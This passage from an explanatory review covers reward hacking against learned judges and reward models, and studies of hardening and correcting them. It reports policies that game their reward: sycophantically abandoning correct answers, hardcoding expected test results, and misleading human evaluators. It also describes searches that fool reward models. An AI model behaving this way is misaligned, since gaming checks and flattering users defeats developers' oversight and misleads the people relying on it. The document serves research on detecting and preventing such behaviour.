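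Some policies should be as capable as the frontier judge, since a weak policy might miss errors in the judge that a stronger one would find. The gold labels should again come from exact programs or experts. Some of the problems should be too hard for the judge to solve. Otherwise it could catch wrong answers by solving the problems itself, and the test would not cover the tasks for which developers most need a judge. The researchers should repeat the test in a second model family, given how much judges of similar size differed in Wang's experiment.

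## Whether judges can be hardened or corrected during training

Even capable judges have errors that a search can find, so developers need ways to remove them. They can harden a judge before anyone optimizes against it, or correct it while the policy trains. Work on image classifiers has focused on hardening, mainly through adversarial training.

### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training adjusts a classifier's weights to minimize its largest error over the allowed changes to each image. The network therefore learns to rely less on fragile features, and because these features help on unaltered images, its accuracy there usually falls.

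Bunzel measured this price for 186 defended image models by comparing each with an undefended network of the same or a similar design.

| Images and perturbation bound | Defended models | Mean adversarial accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Mean loss, exact design matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total (Euclidean) change of 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
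| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The losses are approximate, because about half of the comparisons use a related design for which someone had published a figure, and the undefended figures come from various sources with different training recipes. Still, only two defended models beat their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories and so requires finer distinctions than CIFAR-10. Defended models have this lower accuracy on ordinary inputs even when nobody attacks them.

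### Why a judge's worst case is harder to define

The developer of an image classifier can run the search in adversarial training because a perturbation bound limits where to look and each image keeps its original label. For a judge that gives output o the score r_θ(x, o), the corresponding problem would be to

minimize over weights θ the average, over prompts x, of the maximum over o in S(x) of |r_θ(x, o) − q(x, o)|,

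where S(x) is again the set of outputs that the search may produce and q(x, o) is an output's true quality on the judge's scale. A developer has no exact description of S(x), which changes as the policy learns. Nor does the developer know q for a newly written output, and if a program could compute it, there would be little need for a learned judge. Leaving q out and searching for the highest score doesn't work either. That search finds excellent outputs as well as overrated ones, and training the judge to lower all their scores would penalize the best answers.

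One way around this is to start with an answer that people have already rejected and make small edits, on the assumption that it stays worse than the preferred answer. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on such edits, penalizing them whenever an edited text scored higher than the original. They combined several kinds of edit, from misspelled words to irrelevant sentences. After training, they ran a new search of up to 512 steps against each model, using 100 prompts on which every model had originally ranked the preferred answer first.

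The combined training reduced the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93% to 63%, and of word swaps chosen with gradients from 95% to 65%. But when a second language model proposed replacements that fit the context, the success rate only fell from 99% to 97%, although the search needed more steps. Training against one kind of change often gave little protection against another. Policies usually write fluent text, so these results are a poor sign for how well the hardened reward model would resist them. Even so, a language-model judge preferred policies trained with the hardened reward model in about 46% of comparisons and those trained with the ordinary one in about 43%, with the rest tied.

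### Finding failures through disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, dropped the limit on edits and trained a second policy to write the failures from scratch. Their method needs two reward models, the target R₁ and a comparison model R₂. The attacking policy earns

R₁(x, o) − λ × R₂(x, o), provided that R₁(x, o) is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt.

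The weight λ is usually greater than 1, so the policy is trained to find outputs that the target scores highly and the comparison model scores very low. A filter keeps only those on which the two models disagree far more than normal. For each remaining output, the researchers add a training pair in which an ordinary answer with an above-average score is preferred to the attacking policy's answer. These pairs need no human labels because the method assumes that the comparison model is right.

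That assumption held up fairly well on extreme cases. When the researchers attacked three published reward models, people confirmed 79% to 100% of the sampled pairs as real failures. In a simulation with a gold reward model, the attacking policy's outputs tended to be worse when disagreement was higher (a correlation of −0.70), but disagreement had almost no relation to quality among ordinary outputs (−0.05).

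The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the procedure. Policies trained with the resulting model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main gain was more training steps before optimization became harmful. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policies worse, perhaps because the failures were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

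### Retraining on variants of known answers

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, labelled each output according to the policy that wrote it. They trained a "good" policy on answers people preferred and a "bad" policy on answers people rejected. They assumed that each policy's outputs would belong to the same class as its training data, and checked this with two large language models. To find failures, they steered the good policy towards answers that the reward model scored low, and the bad policy towards answers that it scored high. At each step, the procedure chose among the policy's five most likely next tokens, using the reward model's score and a term meant to keep the text fluent.

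They generated variants of the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently and kept those that reversed the ranking. This added 4,253 pairs to a dataset of 42,537 and 7,390 to another of 73,907. Retraining from scratch on the enlarged data preserved most of the clean accuracy, but continuing to train the existing model on the added pairs alone did not. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

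The retrained reward models were, on average, less affected by padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly more affected by capital letters. Policies optimized with them, through best-of-16 or further training, produced answers that a language model rated as no more harmful than before, and sometimes less harmful. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim to have made reward models robust in general, because no procedure could generate every possible failure.

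### New searches against hardened reward models

Many image defences looked strong until someone attacked them again, so the important test is a new search for failures in the hardened model. Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness on four fixed kinds of change. Those tests can show whether the reward model learned something general, but not whether repeating the search would find new failures in it. *HARVE* (2026) removes directions associated with known exploits from a reward model's final layer, without retraining. This improves results on a fixed benchmark of 1,203 pairs, but that benchmark doesn't test whether a new search would find failures in the edited model either.

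Bukharin and colleagues repeated their search, training a new attacking policy against each hardened reward model, and after two rounds the attack no longer succeeded. This is much better evidence, although every attack had the same design. It could find an error only if a comparison model disagreed with the target, so it would miss any error that both models shared.

Ordinary policy training can find errors that such a search misses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies to patients, using a reward model trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations. They recorded the habits that the policy had learned to exploit, then built about 15,000 new pairs in which a reply with at least one of these habits ranked below a high-scoring reply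 with none. They added these pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model and started training a new policy.

In the new run, as in the old one, ratings on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Most of the exploits were new. The reward model's clean accuracy was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% afterwards, so an ordinary test would have detected neither the old weaknesses nor the new ones. Baldo and colleagues tested this on only one task, but their result resembles that for the Go program KataGo, where training against one trick left others for a new opponent to find.

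*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences by training the same policies with each. One task measured sycophancy, or how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Another measured how often a model cheats at programming, for example by writing the expected test results directly into the program. The table gives the results for one model with 8 billion parameters.

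| Defence | Sycophancy | Cheating on programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, no defence | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Retraining on exploits from an attacking policy | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Separate detector of exploits | 36.4% | 18.4% |

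Every defence helped, but none brought cheating close to its starting level. The detector did best, but Beigi and colleagues devised it, so an independent comparison would be useful. They think Bukharin and colleagues' method did less well because reward models trained on the same data share its biases.

Hardening barely changed the reward models' accuracy on clean inputs. It fell from 63.3% to 62.9% in Tamber and colleagues' tests and rose from 83.3% to 84.0% in Bukharin and colleagues'. Pathmanathan and Huang's two models lost 0.6 and 1.7 points, or about 3 and 9 of the 512 test pairs in each dataset. Image classifiers lose far more accuracy on average when hardened, but they also gain more robustness. Defended CIFAR-10 classifiers withstand a strong standard attack on about half of all images, while edits meant to change the ranking given by Tamber and colleagues' hardened model still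 succeeded in 63% to 97% of attempts. Nobody knows how much accuracy a judge would lose if it were made reliable on everything a policy might write.

### Combining several reward models

A reward-model ensemble scores each output with several models and uses the average, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This works well if the models make different mistakes, because an output must then fool several at once. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, averaging removed about half of the added sycophancy and a third of the added cheating. A disagreement penalty may add little, since Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement was barely related to the quality of ordinary outputs.

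Ensembles can't correct errors that all their members share. For example, Zhou's ensemble of judges from three model families still accepted most of the wrong answers after self-play.

### Correcting the judge as the policy changes

A deployed image classifier stays fixed while attackers adapt to it, but a developer can keep correcting a judge as the policy trains. An early experiment showed how much this can matter. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the true score. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a reward predictor learned from their choices while the agent trained on its predictions. People kept comparing new clips of the agent's latest behaviour. With about 5,500 comparisons, roughly five hours of human work, agents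 made substantial progress on most of the games.

The researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated labels based on the true score. Results were poor because the predictor had learned only part of the true reward from the agent's early behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless identical volleys. Comparisons from later in training would have included such volleys and shown that they earned nothing. This fits the argument that poor robustness mostly increases the number of labels needed, at least on tasks where an observer can see what went wrong.

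Baldo and colleagues tested a way to correct the reward without retraining the reward model. Every five training steps, a large language model checked 32 of the policy's outputs for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and wrote a new penalty for each one it found. A smaller model checked every later output for these habits, and each match lowered the reward by 0.5. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay". In a creative-writing task, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

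The penalties raised the final counselling rating from 3.37 to 3.80 and the final creative-writing score from 54.8 to 60.5. Stopping early would have achieved part of this, since the counselling policy without penalties peaked at 3.69, but the policy with penalties peaked at 3.92. Language models supplied the ratings, and another grader also favoured the policy trained with penalties. The method can only penalize habits that have already appeared in the outputs and that a language model identifies as bad.

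Several of these defences aren't available to the owner of a deployed image classifier. The owner can't limit how long an attacker searches, restart the attacker from an earlier state, or ask people to label the attacker's failed attempts. The owner also can't penalize a habit for becoming too common when the classifier has to label each photograph separately. A classifier has no separate question to answer before it sees the input, whereas a judge can solve a mathematics problem before reading the policy's answer. Adversarial training, ensembles and detectors are available for both classifiers and judges.

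### A judge trained alongside the policy

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) took updating much further by making a continually trained judge the only source of reward. The developer supplies a set of good reference answers, and the judge learns to estimate the probability that an answer comes from this set rather than from the current policy. That probability is the policy's reward. As the policy improves, the judge trains on the policy's new outputs and has to find other differences between them and the reference answers. Nobody has to label the answers, because the source of each one is already known.

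The researchers tested this on three tasks where a program could check the answers, but used the program's verdicts only to measure the results.

| Task | Exact checker as the reward | Co-trained judge as the reward | Direct training on reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 94.9% | 0.5% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 85.8% | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| Converting chemical notation to formulas | 67.9% | 81.6% | 94.5% |

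The co-trained judge matched or beat the exact checker on all three tasks, though the comparison somewhat favours the judge because its runs lasted longer. The judge's size also mattered. On the arithmetic puzzles, the policy reached 71.8% accuracy with a judge of 1.7 billion parameters and the 87.8% in the table with one of 32 billion. In multiplication, the judge's accuracy at spotting the policy's answers fell towards 50% as the policy improved. This was a good sign, because a correct product is the same whichever source it comes from.

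In a test from the same paper, the policy had to write abstracts of research papers, and a frozen judge scored them. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, though the policy's instructions didn't mention this. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, knew the subject area and saw a real abstract next to each generated one. The rewards it gave rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With a co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed diverse. The two judges were different models and gave different kinds of reward, so updating the judge may not explain the whole difference.

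Training was less stable on the hardest task, writing a grant proposal's abstract from the proposal's title. The judge's accuracy on the policy's latest outputs repeatedly fell and recovered, as the policy found new ways to fool it and the judge learned to recognize them. Accuracy on older outputs stayed high because the researchers kept including them in the judge's training data. This addresses the worry that a repeatedly corrected judge might forget old exploits while learning new ones.

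A co-trained judge rewards resemblance to the reference answers, which is the same as correctness only on some tasks. In multiplication, an answer matches the reference only if it is correct. But a grant abstract written from a title alone can resemble a real one by describing preliminary findings that don't exist. Biomedical scientists who compared real and generated abstracts mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The policy had learned to write convincing abstracts without learning to plan good research. The method also can't teach a policy to do much better than its references, because an unusually good answer would stand out as generated.

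### Outputs that people cannot label

Correction fails if the people providing labels make the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose people compare an exploit with a correct answer and prefer the exploit 60% of the time. With enough of these comparisons, a reward model trained with the usual formula will score the exploit higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. More labels would only reinforce the wrong ranking. This is a realistic concern, since optimized policies misled the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Experts can also disagree. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly about language models' replies even when using the same criteria.

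Updating the judge without reliable labels may hide the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods in which a reward model and a policy train against each other without new human labels at every step. It warns that the two can settle into a new, less visible form of reward hacking. A developer would see known exploits disappear and scores stabilize, as if the correction had worked.

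Christiano and colleagues let people say they couldn't compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the training data. This avoids false labels, but the reward predictor still has to score behaviour like that in the excluded clips, by extrapolating from easier cases. Adam Gleave proposes letting the judge itself answer "I don't know" and pass the output to a more careful procedure, such as a debate between AI systems.

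How much abstention helps depends on how well the judge recognizes its own errors. Suppose a policy writes 10,000 outputs, of which 100 contain an exploit, and the judge abstains on 90% of the exploits and 5% of everything else. Reviewers then have to check 585 outputs instead of 10,000, though only 90 of the 585 contain an exploit. The other ten exploits still earn a reward, so training may make whatever distinguishes them more common. Training could then favor outputs that exploit errors in when the judge abstains, as well as errors in its scores.

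Beigi and colleagues' detector partially tests the idea. It uses the reward model's internal signals to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine, and reduces the reward when that probability is low. They trained it against a policy that was rewarded more for escaping detection, then froze the detector while the final policy trained. Cheating still rose from 3.8% to 18.4%, although this was much less than with any other defence they compared. They chose tasks with known exploits and some way to check the results, so the detector's success is weak evidence about outputs that nobody can check.

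Developers would also have to decide what reward to give an output when the judge abstains. A low reward trains the policy to avoid outputs the judge has trouble evaluating, including correct answers to hard problems. A neutral reward avoids this, but the policy learns nothing from those outputs until the more careful procedure reaches a verdict.
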